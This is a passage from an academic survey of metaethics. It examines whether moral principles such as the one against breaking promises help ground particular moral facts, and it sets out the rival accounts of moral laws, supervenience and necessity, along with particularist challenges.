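Bhogal's objection applies to Fogal and Risberg's own explanation. He asks non-naturalists, who think moral properties are a kind of their own, which fact about moral principles is meant to explain supervenience. One possible answer is the content of the true principle, for example that acts are right if they maximize utility. Bhogal compares this answer with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A square peg with one-inch sides doesn't fit into a round hole one inch across. We could try to explain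 this by describing every particle in the peg and exactly how somebody pushed it. But most of these details make no difference, because the peg would also have failed to go in if it had been pushed another way. The shapes and solidity of the peg and the board explain the failure much better.

Bhogal thinks the content of the true moral theory is like the exact way of pushing, because the moral would still supervene on the natural if utilitarianism were false and some other moral theory were true. One might object that utilitarianism, if true, is necessarily true, and that on standard theories any conditional that starts from an impossibility is trivially true. But then "if utilitarianism were false, supervenience would fail" would also be true, and it seems plainly false. Scientists also reason from impossible suppositions without treating the results as trivial, as when they say that diamond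 would conduct electricity better if it did not have covalent bonds.

A better explanation would cite two general features of the principles: they are necessary, and together with the natural facts they determine all the moral facts. Bhogal grants that these features explain supervenience, but the second is almost as puzzling as supervenience itself. The laws of physics connect electric charge with other physical properties, without deriving it from facts of another kind. Similarly, the basic moral principles might have connected moral properties only with each other, as does the principle that whatever is vicious is wrong. A naturalist can easily explain why the principles connect moral properties with natural facts. Bhogal suggests that a non-naturalist could say that moral properties are, by their nature, explained by natural ones.

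This objection weakens the inference from supervenience to laws. If non-naturalists have to appeal to the nature of moral properties anyway, that appeal may explain much of what the laws were meant to explain. But the objection does not show that principles play no part in making Ann's act wrong. It also does not favour Berker, who likewise has to explain why his summaries lead from natural facts to moral ones.

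### Two models of a moral law

Fogal and Risberg offer two accounts of what an explanatory principle could be. The first, which they call the *nomic view*, treats moral principles like the metaphysical laws that some philosophers find behind all grounding. They use Martin Glazier's symbol for such laws. The law connecting crimson with red looks like this:

x is crimson ≪ₓ x is red

It means roughly that a thing's being crimson makes it red. The symbol itself supplies the generality, so the law is not a claim about all the crimson things there are, and its instances do not explain it. It holds even in a world that contains nothing crimson. The law about promises would be:

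x breaks a promise ≪ₓ x is pro tanto wrong

Berker worries that English can hardly express this symbol. Fogal and Risberg reply that they see no reason why everyday English should already have a word for every basic feature of reality. They cite Rudolf Carnap, who compared natural language to a crude pocket knife, useful for a hundred purposes but worse than a special tool for some of them.

Fogal and Risberg answer the redundancy problem by distinguishing two senses of "fully grounds". In the first sense, a full ground supplies everything in the explanation, including the connection between the facts. Ann's broken promise does not fully ground the wrongness of her act in this sense, because the law supplies the connection. In the second sense, a full ground supplies all the *particular* facts in the explanation. The broken promise is then a full ground, but the law still has a role in the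 explanation. Either way, the law specifies every particular fact that matters, which is all that Berker can reasonably ask of it. The rest of his objection is that such a law must secretly mention itself. Fogal and Risberg reply that they take the notion of a law as primitive, so they need not translate it into a sentence that refers to itself.

Their other model, *moral platonism*, draws on work by Knut Skarsaune and begins with ordinary language. We call a particular person good, but we also call pleasure good, which is a kind of thing. "Lying is wrong yet widespread" must be about lying as a kind, since no single lie is widespread. With most words, we understand claims about a kind through claims about its members. For example, a dinosaur species was 50 feet tall if its adult members normally were. Platonists think moral words work the other way round: for a particular act to be wrong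 is for it to belong to a wrong kind.

The explanation of Ann's wrongdoing is then that her act was a case of promise-breaking, and that promise-breaking is a wrong kind of act. This avoids Berker's dilemma. His intensional and hyperintensional principles are generalizations about acts, whereas "promise-breaking is wrong" here ascribes a property to the kind itself. It doesn't specify what grounds the wrongness of any particular act, so it does not imply its own redundancy.

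But if promise-breaking is a wrong kind, promise-breaking on a Tuesday is presumably a wrong kind too, and no act is wrong because it belongs to the second kind. Fogal and Risberg acknowledge this problem, which Berker raised with them, and admit that they cannot say exactly which truths about kinds explain anything. They point out that similar difficulties arise for kinds outside ethics. Even if they are right, moving from acts to kinds does not solve the problem, which Berker had already raised against intensional principles with the same example.

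### Two kinds of grounding

In *How Principles Ground*, David Enoch answers the dilemma with a version of the proposal that there are two kinds of grounding, which he calls *moral* and *metaphysical*. On this view, the moral explanation of why Ann acted wrongly does not need the principle about promises, but the metaphysical explanation does.

A comparison with legal rules makes this easier to believe. If a traffic court asks why someone's driving was illegal, it is enough to answer that she went through a red light. But a philosopher who asked how driving through a red light could be illegal at all would also want to hear about the rule and how it came into force.

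Enoch argues that we need the distinction for other purposes too. Moral philosophers disagree about whether people's reasons all come from their desires. Metaethicists ask whether facts about reasons ultimately consist in facts about desires. With two kinds of grounding, a non-naturalist can answer yes to the first question and no to the second. She would hold that a desire fully grounds a reason morally, but fully grounds it metaphysically only together with a principle about desires.

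Berker objects that metaphysical and moral grounding would then interact mysteriously. Enoch replies that it is in the nature of moral grounding that whenever a principle and some natural facts together metaphysically ground a moral fact, the natural facts alone fully morally ground it. He does not offer this as a definition of moral grounding, so it avoids the circularity Berker found in defining one relation in terms of the other.

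In *An Application in Metaethics*, the handout from his 2021 seminar, Berker makes two objections to the link. One is that it merely postulates that the two relations go together. Enoch denies that the metaphysical grounding explains the moral grounding, so their match remains unexplained, and adding that the match lies in the nature of moral grounding doesn't help.

Berker's other objection is more damaging, because it shows that the link runs in the wrong direction. According to the link, if the principle and the broken promise metaphysically ground the wrongness, then the broken promise fully morally grounds it. But Berker wanted to know why the principle and the broken promise metaphysically ground the wrongness. Moreover, anyone can derive the same conditional without mentioning the nature of moral grounding. Only facts can ground anything, so if the principle and the broken promise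 ground the wrongness, then the principle is true and Ann broke her promise. According to the principle, any broken promise fully morally grounds the wrongness of the act, so Ann's does too. This derivation uses no special connection between metaphysical and moral grounding, and it doesn't clarify the principle's metaphysical role.

Enoch could reply that principles have this metaphysical role and that nothing explains why. The traffic example makes this reply somewhat appealing, since nobody finds it mysterious that a rule about red lights helps to make driving through one illegal. But a legislature enacted that rule, and we understand how its decisions make things illegal. A non-naturalist has no similar explanation of how the rule against breaking promises helps to make breaking one wrong.

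### Laws that generate facts

Haderlie and Litland think there are many laws, which they compare to mechanisms. One mechanism produces conjunctions and needs both conjuncts as input, while another produces disjunctions and needs only one disjunct.

Haderlie and Litland treat a law as a relation between grounds and what they ground, rather than as a function, because a function yields exactly one output for each input and one fact can ground many others. For example, the fact that Ann broke a promise grounds the fact that she broke a promise or it rained, and also the fact that she broke a promise or it snowed.

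The relation has to be of a special sort, which they call *generative*. If Ann is taller than Ben, the relation between them yields only the fact that Ann is taller than Ben. When the law about promises relates Ann's broken promise to the wrongness of her act, we get the fact that the law relates them and, given that she broke the promise, the wrongness itself. Haderlie and Litland compare laws to rules of inference. Somebody who follows a rule from premises to a conclusion asserts the conclusion, not merely that the rule permits it. Lewis Carroll illustrated the difference in 1895. If you write the rule down as one more premise, you need another rule to get from the longer list of premises to the conclusion, and so on without end. On this diagnosis, Berker's opponents make a similar mistake when they add the moral law to the grounds.

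Haderlie and Litland complete their answer by claiming that for one fact to ground another *just is* for some law to relate the two. Ann's broken promise can then be the full ground of the wrongness, and the law is still indispensable because without it there would be no grounding. They warn against instead defining the law about promises as the relation that holds whenever a broken promise grounds wrongness. The law would then presuppose the grounding and could play no part in bringing it about, so Berker's redundancy problem would return.

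One objection is that a mere relation could not guarantee that an act is wrong. David Lewis objected in this way to a similar theory of the laws of nature, David Armstrong's view that a relation of "necessitation" between properties makes things happen regularly. Lewis said that a relation cannot force anything to happen just by having that name, "any more than one can have mighty biceps just by being called 'Armstrong'". Haderlie and Litland answer that everyone who believes in grounding already accepts that one fact can guarantee another, distinct fact. Assuming that no relation could by its nature provide such a guarantee begs the question against them.

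That is a fair reply to somebody who shares Lewis's general suspicion of necessary connections, but Berker does not. He can ask why we should explain grounding by laws instead of taking grounding as basic and doing without the laws. Haderlie and Litland take the notion of a law as primitive and admit that they do not know how to define generative relations in general. They defend the theory by what it can do. For instance, it lets them define normative grounding as grounding that runs through a normative law, which gives them something like Enoch's distinction without two unrelated relations. They can also describe what non-naturalists mean by a gap between the natural and the moral. If non-naturalists are right, the law about promises does not lie in the nature of wrongness in the way that the law for disjunctions lies in the nature of disjunction.

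### Laws that explain why the grounding holds

Haderlie and Litland also say that the existence of the law makes it the case that Ann's broken promise grounds the wrongness of her act. As in Berker's *Principles as Meta-Grounds*, the law and the broken promise explain different facts, so the law isn't redundant. Other philosophers accept that the two explain different facts without accepting the theory of generative relations.

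Causal explanations seem to have the same structure. Fogal and Risberg note that a law of nature can help to explain an effect without being one of its causes. If a match lights because somebody struck it, the striking is a cause, and the laws of chemistry help to explain why it had that effect. Jonathan Schaffer, whom they cite, thinks that metaphysical explanations have a source, a result, and a link between the two, and a moral law would be a link of this kind.

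Berker's objection that a general truth does not explain its instances applies here too, unless a law is more than a general truth. But defenders argue for their view over the one on which laws are partial grounds by appealing to *moral worth*, the credit people deserve for doing the right thing for the right reasons.

Suppose Carl and Eva have each promised Ben a lift, and both keep their promises. Carl does it because he promised and Ben is counting on him. Eva cares about neither of these things, but she wants to do whatever is right and has worked out that driving Ben is right. Philosophers say that Eva is concerned with rightness *de dicto*, meaning rightness as such, whereas Carl is concerned with it *de re*, meaning the features that in fact make his act right. Many people feel that Eva's act is morally worse than Carl's, or at least deserves less credit.

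If the moral law is among the grounds, however, Carl has responded to only part of what makes his act right. He cares about the promise but may never have thought about the law. To respond to everything that makes the act right, he would also have to care about the moral law, which would make him more like Eva. It is then hard to explain why Carl is the better of the two. If the law only explains why promises matter, Carl's promise is the full ground and he responds to all of it, so the problem does not arise.

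A defender of laws as partial grounds might say that moral worth depends only on how we respond to the natural grounds. She would then have to explain why it should not also depend on how we respond to the law, which on her view is part of what makes the act right.

The premise that Carl is better than Eva is controversial. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, argues that an act has moral worth exactly when the agent is motivated by both her concern for doing what is right and her knowledge that the act is right. On that account, we should want Eva's motive, and Carl gets credit only if he shares it. *One Desire Too Many* defends the more common view that a morally worthy act does not require a desire to promote rightness as such. It argues that some philosophers misunderstand how luck bears on moral worth when they claim that people without this desire do the right thing only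 by luck. Arpaly says in *Moral Worth* that a growing number of philosophers think either Carl's kind of concern or Eva's is enough. If they are right, Carl is no better than Eva, and a theory of moral laws has no difference between them to explain. The argument therefore gives a reason to move the law out of the grounds only to those who already rank Carl above Eva.

### Are non-natural laws the wrong sort of reason?

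A related objection applies to non-naturalists who accept any of these defences. Genocide is wrong because of the suffering and death it causes. If a law in a separate, non-natural part of reality also helps to make it wrong, then its wrongness seems to depend on something that has nothing to do with the victims. Van Doorn (2023), in *A Tension in Some Non-Naturalistic Explanations of Moral Truths*, finds versions of this objection in work by Melis Erdur, Matt Bedke, Max Hayward and Shamik Dasgupta. Hayward's version concerns what we should believe if we learned that there are no non-natural facts. It would seem absurd to conclude that pain was never bad, or to stop comforting somebody in distress.

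Enoch defended non-naturalism against this charge in a 2020 paper, *Thanks, We're Good*. He also formulated one of the conditionals that the charge is based on: if human pain and dog pain share no non-natural property, then, since human pain is bad, dog pain is not bad in itself.

A non-naturalist will say that the objection begs the question. She thinks the non-natural property *is* badness, so caring about it is no odder than caring about whether things are bad. Dasgupta thinks she is not yet entitled to this reply. Suppose a chemist announced that oxygen is zinc. We could object that oxygen is what animals breathe, and that they don't breathe zinc. Likewise, whatever goodness is, we ought to promote it, so someone who identifies it with a non-natural property first has to show that we ought to promote that property.

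Other non-naturalists deny that non-natural properties and laws help to make anything wrong. They say that genocide, for example, is wrong because of the suffering alone. On Richard Chappell's version, the non-natural properties only "mark" which natural features we should respond to. Van Doorn argues that non-naturalists who use laws to explain supervenience cannot give this answer, because their explanation makes the laws responsible for particular moral facts, including the wrongness of genocide.

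This is hard to resist if the law is a partial ground. Van Doorn assumes that what grounds a moral fact also figures in its justification. Enoch can use his distinction to deny this, by saying that only moral grounds justify and that the law is a metaphysical ground. Those who think that the law merely explains the grounding have a similar answer, since on their view the suffering is the full ground. But anyone who keeps asking why suffering should matter will still arrive at a non-natural law. Whether that is objectionable depends on whether every explanation of why something matters has to be a further reason to care about it. It does not have to be in the traffic court case, where the history of the legislation explains why red lights matter legally but is not what a driver should be looking at.

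### The price of each defence

Non-naturalists who follow Fogal and Risberg must accept that some basic connections between natural and moral properties hold necessarily and have no explanation. Fogal and Risberg admit this, but think it better than leaving unexplained why particular moral and natural facts always go together. They also suggest that the principles, perhaps like the fact that seven is prime, belong to the framework within which all possible worlds vary, rather than holding *in* each world. They mean this to clarify the necessity, and do not claim that it makes the necessity less brute. A naturalist could use their strategy without having to accept as much unexplained necessity, since the strategy is neutral about what explains the principles.

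Enoch has to accept two kinds of grounding, moral and metaphysical, which makes it harder to say what non-fundamental facts have in common. The fact that Bob is a bachelor and the fact that he acted wrongly in kicking Alice both hold because of other facts, but on Enoch's view perhaps not in the same sense of "because". Berker adds that the distinction separates ethics from metaethics less than Enoch hopes. Because the two relations are linked, taking a side on what morally grounds reasons will often commit us to a parallel claim about what metaphysically grounds them.

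Haderlie and Litland concede Berker's point about statable principles, and they also leave open whether the moral laws could have been different. If the laws could have been different, an act exactly like Ann's might not have been wrong, so to secure strong supervenience one has to add that the laws exist necessarily.

If laws only explain why the grounding holds, a natural fact fully grounds an act's wrongness, and non-naturalists have to say what is non-natural about wrongness. Van Doorn thinks that this view gives up non-naturalism. Non-naturalists can answer, following Fogal and Risberg, that a natural fact may explain why an act is wrong without explaining what it is to be wrong. But then they need an account of wrongness on which its nature doesn't determine which acts are wrong, and the law alone has to determine this.

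## What would make a principle a law

Suppose that killing is always wrong. Then killing on a Tuesday is always wrong too, and if the first claim holds necessarily, so does the second. But the day contributes nothing to the wrongness. Berker used an example like this to argue that necessary connections do not in general explain their instances. People who believe in explanatory laws can accept the example and reply that only some necessary connections are laws. They then need a test that counts "killing is wrong" as a law but not "killing on a Tuesday is wrong", although both would be general and necessary truths.

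### Choosing among necessary truths

Rosen (2017), in *What is a Moral Law?*, looks for such a test. He explores *bridge-law non-naturalism*, on which moral laws are partial grounds of particular moral facts. Philosophers of science ask what form the laws of nature take and which facts of that form are laws, and Rosen asks both questions about morality. On the first, he proposes that moral laws have this form:

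□ₙ∀x(φx → Fx)

The formula means that it is normatively necessary (the box with its subscript) that whatever is φ is F, where φ is a condition such as being a killing and F is a moral property such as wrongness. Since grounding doesn't appear in the formula, a law of this form avoids the redundancy that Berker found in hyperintensional principles. But "killing on a Tuesday is wrong" has the same form, so something else must distinguish it from the laws. Rosen explores three strategies for drawing this distinction, and Berker tests two of them in *An Application in Metaethics*.

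On the *Essential List Proposal*, the nature of a moral property determines which features are candidates for producing it. (The list contains features, not cases with verdicts.) Being a killing might be a candidate for making acts wrong, while being a killing on a Tuesday is not. "Whatever is φ is wrong" is then a law if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is normatively necessary that whatever is φ is wrong.
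- It lies in the nature of wrongness that *if* this is normatively necessary, then this necessity and an act's being φ together fully ground the act's wrongness.

Because of the "if", the nature of wrongness does not determine which candidates really make acts wrong. Rosen wants to leave this open because people who disagree about a substantive moral question do not seem to disagree about what wrongness is. A pacifist and a soldier can understand wrongness equally well and still disagree about whether it is wrong to kill in war.

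Berker's counterexample involves two moral theorists. One thinks that killing is always wrong, and the other thinks that it is always wrong unless it is necessary to save one's own life. Both theories are serious enough that "killing" and "killing not needed to save one's own life" should both be candidates. If the first theorist is right, it is normatively necessary that killing is wrong. Whatever follows logically from a normative necessity is also normatively necessary, so it is normatively necessary that killing not needed to save one's own life is wrong. Both generalizations then count as laws. If Gertrude kills Hugo while her own life is in no danger, her act is wrong both because it is a killing and because it is a killing not needed to save her life, even though the second explanation comes from the mistaken theory.

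One could accept that Gertrude's act is wrong on both grounds. Berker replies that her act was also a killing on a Tuesday, which the proposal does not count as a ground because it was never a candidate. But if killing is always wrong, the absence of a threat to Gertrude's life is as irrelevant as the day of the week. It seems arbitrary to treat the two differently just because a false theory says that such a threat matters.

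A natural repair is to exclude from the laws any narrow generalization that holds only because a wider one does. Rosen's *Basic Necessity Proposal* develops this idea. A normative necessity is *basic* if no other normative necessity about the same moral property even partly grounds it. All basic necessities are laws. There are also derivative laws, whose features ground those in the basic ones. For example, if "harming is wrong" is basic and an act's being a killing grounds its being a harming, then "killing is wrong" is also a law. Rosen thinks "killing on a Tuesday is wrong" is obviously grounded in "killing is wrong", so it is not basic.

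Berker doubts this. He compares "everyone in this room is under seven feet tall" with "everyone in this room who was born after 1990 is under seven feet tall". His own height helps to ground the first claim but not the second, so the first cannot ground the second. This comparison is weak against Rosen, because believers in moral laws deny that particular acts ground those laws the way people's heights ground a claim about everyone in the room.

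Two other objections are that the proposal counts as laws some principles that shouldn't be. Berker points out that "whatever is wrong is wrong" is normatively necessary, and no other necessity seems to ground it. It would therefore be a law, and an act's wrongness would help to ground itself. Rosen himself imagines a world in which "whatever causes pain is wrong" and "whatever is wrong causes pain" are both basic. An act's wrongness would then help to explain why it causes pain, when the explanation should run the other way.

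Rosen could exclude both examples by requiring φ to be a non-normative condition. That would fit a view about *bridge* laws, but it would also stipulate that explanation runs from the non-normative to the moral. An account of moral laws should ideally explain why it runs that way.

Stamatiadis-Bréhier attributes another idea to Rosen, that moral principles involve relations between *universals*, the properties that many things can share, as in Armstrong's theory of the laws of nature. On this view, the property of being a killing would necessitate the property of being wrong. The property of being a killing on a Tuesday need not do so, even though every such killing is wrong. This gives the right answer about Tuesdays, but it takes as basic which properties necessitate which, so it provides no independent way to tell that killing necessitates wrongness and killing on a Tuesday does not.

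### How necessary a moral law has to be

All of Rosen's proposals use normative necessity rather than the stronger metaphysical kind. Hattiangadi (2018) explains his definition in *Moral supervenience*. A proposition is *fact-independent* if it is true and would still have been true whatever the non-normative facts had been. The principle that breaking a promise is pro tanto wrong is a plausible example, since it would still have been true if trains had never existed or if nobody had ever promised anything. "Nobody in Ann's street acted wrongly last year" is not fact-independent, because somebody there might have robbed a neighbour. A proposition is normatively necessary if it is fact-independent, or if it is true in every possible world where all the actual fact-independent moral principles hold.

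Rosen's reason for choosing this weaker necessity is that he thinks non-naturalists cannot account for the stronger one. In Hattiangadi's simplified version, his argument runs as follows:

1. If the moral supervenes on the natural with metaphysical necessity, then goodness is necessarily equivalent to some natural condition, perhaps an endless one of the form "N₁ or N₂ or …".
2. Whatever is metaphysically necessary is so because of the nature of something.
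3. If the equivalence lies in the nature of goodness, then goodness has a definition in natural terms, which non-naturalists deny.
4. The equivalence does not lie in the nature of natural things either. What it is to be a proton, for instance, has nothing to do with goodness.
5. So non-naturalists should deny that the moral supervenes on the natural with metaphysical necessity.

Stephanie Leary has proposed a way out between the third and fourth steps. She suggests that some properties might have natures that involve both the normative and the non-normative. For example, it might be part of the nature of pain both that anyone whose C-fibres are firing is in pain and that painful experiences are bad. Hattiangadi answers that pain's existence would then guarantee that badness exists, so pain would constitute badness, which a non-naturalist cannot accept. But even if whatever constitutes a thing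 must guarantee it, it doesn't follow that whatever guarantees a thing constitutes it.

Hattiangadi's own argument does not depend on where necessities come from. Suppose utilitarianism is true, and the driver of a runaway trolley may kill one person to save five. We can still coherently describe a world with exactly the same natural facts in which the driver may not kill the one. Deontologists believe our own world is like this. They might be mistaken, but they do not misunderstand the word "may".

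The description would be incoherent if some bridge principle were true by definition or determined what our moral words refer to. Hattiangadi imagines a community of "Evils" to show that no bridge principle has this status. They speak as we do, except they call painful things good where we call pleasant things good. If "pleasure is to some extent good" determined what "good" refers to, the Evils would merely be using the word for something else. But we seem to disagree with them about what is good.

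But not everything we can coherently describe is possible. We can describe a world in which water is not H₂O, although no such world is possible, because "water" refers to whatever that natural stuff really is. Hattiangadi argues that non-naturalists cannot treat moral words like this, since they think "good" refers to the same non-natural property however the natural facts turn out. She concludes that the world in which the driver may not kill the one is possible, and that strong supervenience is false.

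Non-naturalists who think the basic principles are metaphysically necessary can reply that the false alternatives are coherent but impossible. Hattiangadi objects that they cannot explain that necessity. But Fogal and Risberg already accept that some basic connections between natural and moral properties are necessary without explanation, so the objection restates a known disadvantage of their view but does not refute it.

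Hattiangadi instead recommends the view that the basic moral principles are true but could have been false. Even without metaphysical necessity, these principles still apply to cases that never arise. For example, somebody exactly like Martin Luther King in every natural respect would have been a good person, because when we ask what would have been so, we keep the moral principles fixed and change only what the question requires. Among worlds that share their basic moral principles, there is also no moral difference without a natural one. Nothing explains why these principles hold in our world and not in others, but the same is true of the laws of nature if they are contingent, and Hattiangadi sees no reason why this should be a bigger problem in ethics.

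Many people can easily believe that gravity could have been weaker, but will find it harder to accept that Hitler could have done everything he did without doing wrong. Hattiangadi allows that the natures of moral properties may rule out such shocking cases, since a single milder exception is enough to refute strong supervenience.

It is also unclear whether normative necessity is weaker than metaphysical necessity. If it is, then whenever a supposition forces us to give up either a metaphysical necessity or a moral principle, we should give up the moral principle. Suppose that either water had not been H₂O or breaking promises had been innocent. The ranking implies that water would still have been H₂O and breaking promises would have been innocent. It is far from clear that we should accept this conclusion, and if we should not, the two kinds of necessity cannot simply be ranked by strength.

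### The simplest informative system

Humeans give a best-system account of the laws of nature, and its moral counterpart solves the Tuesday puzzle without appealing to the nature of wrongness. On this moral account, as *Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws* describes it, the moral laws are the axioms of whichever system of true moral generalizations best balances simplicity and information.

Once a system contains the axiom "killing is wrong", adding "killing on a Tuesday is wrong" makes it longer but no more informative, so the claim about Tuesdays is a theorem. The claim "killing that isn't needed to save one's own life is wrong" is also a theorem, so Gertrude's case poses no problem.

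The account does less well when two features always occur together. If a utilitarian God existed, a system built on God's commands could be just as informative as one built on happiness, and nearly as simple. Robinson objects that we have no reason to expect the axioms of the best system to show what depends on what.

His main objection applies to any view on which moral principles are generalizations, which is what he means by calling them "laws". He thinks principles explain particular obligations and support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, and that mere generalizations do neither. If all the coins in my pocket are pennies, that does not explain why any one of them is a penny, since its being a penny is part of what makes the generalization true. Nor does it imply that the quarter on my desk would have been a penny if I had put it in my pocket. A moral principle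 about promises, by contrast, does support the claim that if Robinson had promised to feed his neighbours' cats, he would have been obligated to feed them.

Defenders of the best system could explain the case of the cats by borrowing Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, on which we keep the laws fixed when we consider what would have happened. Robinson accepts that this would let us infer the obligation from the principle, but he thinks it gets the order of dependence wrong. The laws would depend on actual moral facts, and what Robinson would have owed his neighbours would depend on the laws. So his obligation in the imagined case would ultimately depend on what people have actually been obligated to do. Robinson holds instead that principles determine both actual and merely possible obligations.

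The defender might also say that moral generalizations explain because they describe real relations of dependence, such as the one between a promise and an obligation. Robinson answers that these relations, or whatever underlies them, would then do the explaining, so they would better deserve to be called moral principles. This reply shows that a generalization's explanatory power comes from something else, but not that we should stop calling the generalization a principle.

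Robinson proposes that moral principles are *dispositions*, or powers. A glass breaks when dropped because it is fragile, and fragility is a property of the glass, not a general claim about glasses. Similarly, agents have a power to obligate themselves by promising, and every person has a power to obligate others not to kill them. This view avoids the puzzle about Tuesdays because Hugo's power to obligate Gertrude does not depend on the day of the week.

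But Ann and Dora each have their own power to bind themselves, and the two powers work in the same way. If nothing explains this, the match looks like luck, which was Fogal and Risberg's complaint about Berker. If both women have the power because they are agents, a general connection between being an agent and having the power explains the match. That connection looks much like the sort of law the powers were supposed to replace.

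### Explanation without strict laws

Rosen's laws hold in every case they cover, but most moral principles people state in conversation seem less strict. *Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) argues that sentences such as "stealing is wrong" are *generics*, like "tigers are striped". Generics can be true despite exceptions, and they do not specify how many cases have to fit. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only adult females lay them, and "ticks carry Lyme disease" is true although only about one tick in a hundred does. "Books are paperbacks" is false even though most of them are. Similarly, "stealing is wrong" does not answer the question of how many acts of stealing are wrong, as "most of them" would. Adding "usually" to "stealing is wrong" changes its meaning only slightly, which is a standard linguistic test for generics.

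If moral principles are generics, they give little support to verdicts about particular acts. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" does not justify inferring that a particular mosquito carries it. It seems safer to infer from "frogs jump" that a particular frog jumps, but *Moral Principles as Generics* attributes this to what we already know about how many frogs jump. Generics can still explain particular cases. For example, a tiger is striped because it is a tiger and tigers are striped. On this view, a moral principle can explain why one theft was wrong without giving us good grounds to expect that the next will be wrong.

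The evidence from language does not settle what the underlying moral truths are like. "Bishops move diagonally" also looks like a generic, but the rule behind it has no exceptions. *Moral Principles as Generics* uses this example to show how varied generics are, but the example also means that "stealing is wrong" could be a casual way of stating a strict law, such as "all stealing is pro tanto wrong".

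In *Scientific Explanation and Moral Explanation*, Leibowitz (2011) questions whether moral explanations need exceptionless principles. Moral philosophers have looked for such principles for centuries without agreeing that anyone has found one. Leibowitz thinks they kept looking because they assumed, mostly without argument, something like Hempel's deductive model of explanation. He finds no argument for the model even in Hempel and Oppenheim's classic 1948 paper. Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The glass warms and expands first, so the mercury drops. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass, so it rises. Hempel and Oppenheim say that laws of thermal expansion are part of this explanation, but the account they started from doesn't mention any laws, so they have to add them.

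This is a good reason not to reject a moral explanation just because it leaves out a principle. It is weaker evidence that no law is involved. The mercury would not have risen if mercury did not expand when heated, even if an explanation of the rise leaves that fact out.

Stamatiadis-Bréhier suggests that what belongs in an explanation also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Harris sparrows in the same flock differ in colour. One group of biologists may explain this by the birds' genes and another by their competition for food, and both explanations can be correct. Likewise, a historian who asks why Richard Nixon acted immorally may want the details of the Watergate affair, while a moral theorist may want to know which general kind of wrongdoing it was, and only the theorist needs a principle. Stamatiadis-Bréhier adds that to predict verdicts on new cases, we need the principle to hold,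 whether or not it is something beyond its instances.

### Four marks of a law-like principle

The accounts differ on what laws are, but together they suggest four marks that a law-like principle should have. The four do not appear as a set in any one account.

1. *It covers unseen cases.* The principle implies a verdict on acts that nobody has yet judged. Mark Lance and Margaret Little, whose view Robinson discusses, add that each confirmed instance of a law gives some reason to expect the others to conform.
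2. *It supports counterfactuals.* The principle tells us what would have been right or wrong if the facts had been different.
3. *It ignores irrelevant additions.* The principle does not mention the day of the week or any other detail that makes no moral difference, and adding such a detail to a case does not change the verdict.
4. *It identifies what does the making.* The feature that it mentions makes acts right or wrong, and does not merely accompany whatever does.

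A principle can have some of these marks without the others. "All the coins in my pocket are pennies" covers coins I have not looked at, but it does not support the claim that a quarter would have been a penny if it had been in my pocket. "Killing on a Tuesday is wrong" covers unseen cases and supports counterfactuals, but the day is irrelevant. If there were a utilitarian God, "an act is right if and only if God commands it" would have the first three marks, although a utilitarian would deny that the commands make acts right. A generic principle may identify what makes acts of stealing wrong and still give only weak guidance about whether the next one is wrong.

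| Mark | List | Summary | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers unseen cases | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supports counterfactuals | No | If it holds necessarily | Yes |
| Ignores irrelevant additions | No | If it omits idle details | Yes |
| Identifies what does the making | No | If it includes "because" | Yes |

A list has none of the marks of a law. It may record that Gertrude killed Hugo on a Tuesday and that her act was wrong, but it doesn't show whether the killing or the day made the act wrong. Rosen's laws have the fourth mark even though their wording does not mention grounding, because he counts a generalization as a law only if the feature it links to a moral property helps to ground that property.

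Berker's preferred principle about promises also has all four marks, so a principle can be fully law-like and still be a summary. Robinson distinguishes two ways of supporting a counterfactual, and this is the remaining difference between a summary and a law. We can infer from either one that Dora would act wrongly if she broke her promise, but only a law would help make this true.

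## Whether morality has principles at all

Berker and his opponents disagree about what the principle about promises does, but both assume that some such principle is true. *Particularists* doubt this, or doubt that much depends on it. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who has done the most to develop their position, starts from the claim that a fact that is a reason for an act in one situation may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. If he is right, breaking a promise may not always be pro tanto wrong.

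### Holism about reasons

Dancy's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasons are *holistic*. For any feature that counts for or against an act in one possible case, there is another possible case in which it counts for nothing or counts the other way.
2. A moral principle has to pick out a feature that counts the same way wherever it occurs.
3. So morality does not depend on principles.

According to Berker's seminar handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), Dancy originally held that there are no substantial, finite and exceptionless moral principles, or at least that we should not expect any. He later claimed only that moral thought and judgment are possible without a suitable supply of such principles, which could be true even if a few principles held. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he calls principles at best crutches that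 a morally sensitive person would not need.

Holism goes further than Ross's claim that other considerations can outweigh a promise. Ross thinks Ann's promise to Ben still counts when she drives an injured neighbour to hospital, but Dancy thinks a promise in some cases does not count at all.

Fogal and Risberg's objection to Berker relied on the common assumption that a full ground necessitates what it grounds. That assumption is false if a promise fully grounds a reason in one case but grounds none in another. Anyone who follows Dancy here can therefore reject the starting point of their objection, but will find it even harder to explain why Dora's case should match Ann's.

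### Pleasure in cruelty and promises under threat

The fact that an act would give somebody pleasure is usually a reason to do it. Holists claim that it can also be a reason against the act, which *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) illustrates with Tyler, who tortures a cat for fun. We can test this claim by imagining a second boy who does the same thing but is bored throughout. If pleasure always counts in an act's favour, Tyler's act is slightly better than the second boy's. Most people would say that it is worse, or at least no better.

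A hedonistic utilitarian can reply that Tyler's pleasure does count in favour of the act, but that the cat's pain greatly outweighs it. On this view, we recoil from Tyler's enjoyment because of what it reveals about him, and we mistake a judgment about him for a judgment about his act. This explanation is coherent, but it will mainly appeal to people who already have other reasons to think all pleasure is good.

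Suppose that Ben got Ann to promise him a lift by threatening to hurt her. Dancy thinks that such a promise gives her no reason to drive him. It is harder here to argue that the promise still gives her a reason but something outweighs it, because Ann seems to owe Ben nothing if he threatened her, whereas she still owed him an explanation when she helped her neighbour.

A better reply is that the full ground is that Ann *freely* promised, not just that she promised, and that this always counts. Berker thinks the dispute over Dancy's examples mostly depends on replies of this kind. Another reply distinguishes basic reasons from derivative ones. In one of Dancy's examples, a journal has already published two of my articles on a topic, and this is a reason both for and against publishing a third. But the number of earlier articles probably matters only because of something else, such as what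 readers would gain from another one. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that none of the reasons in Dancy's examples are ultimate. He finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act.

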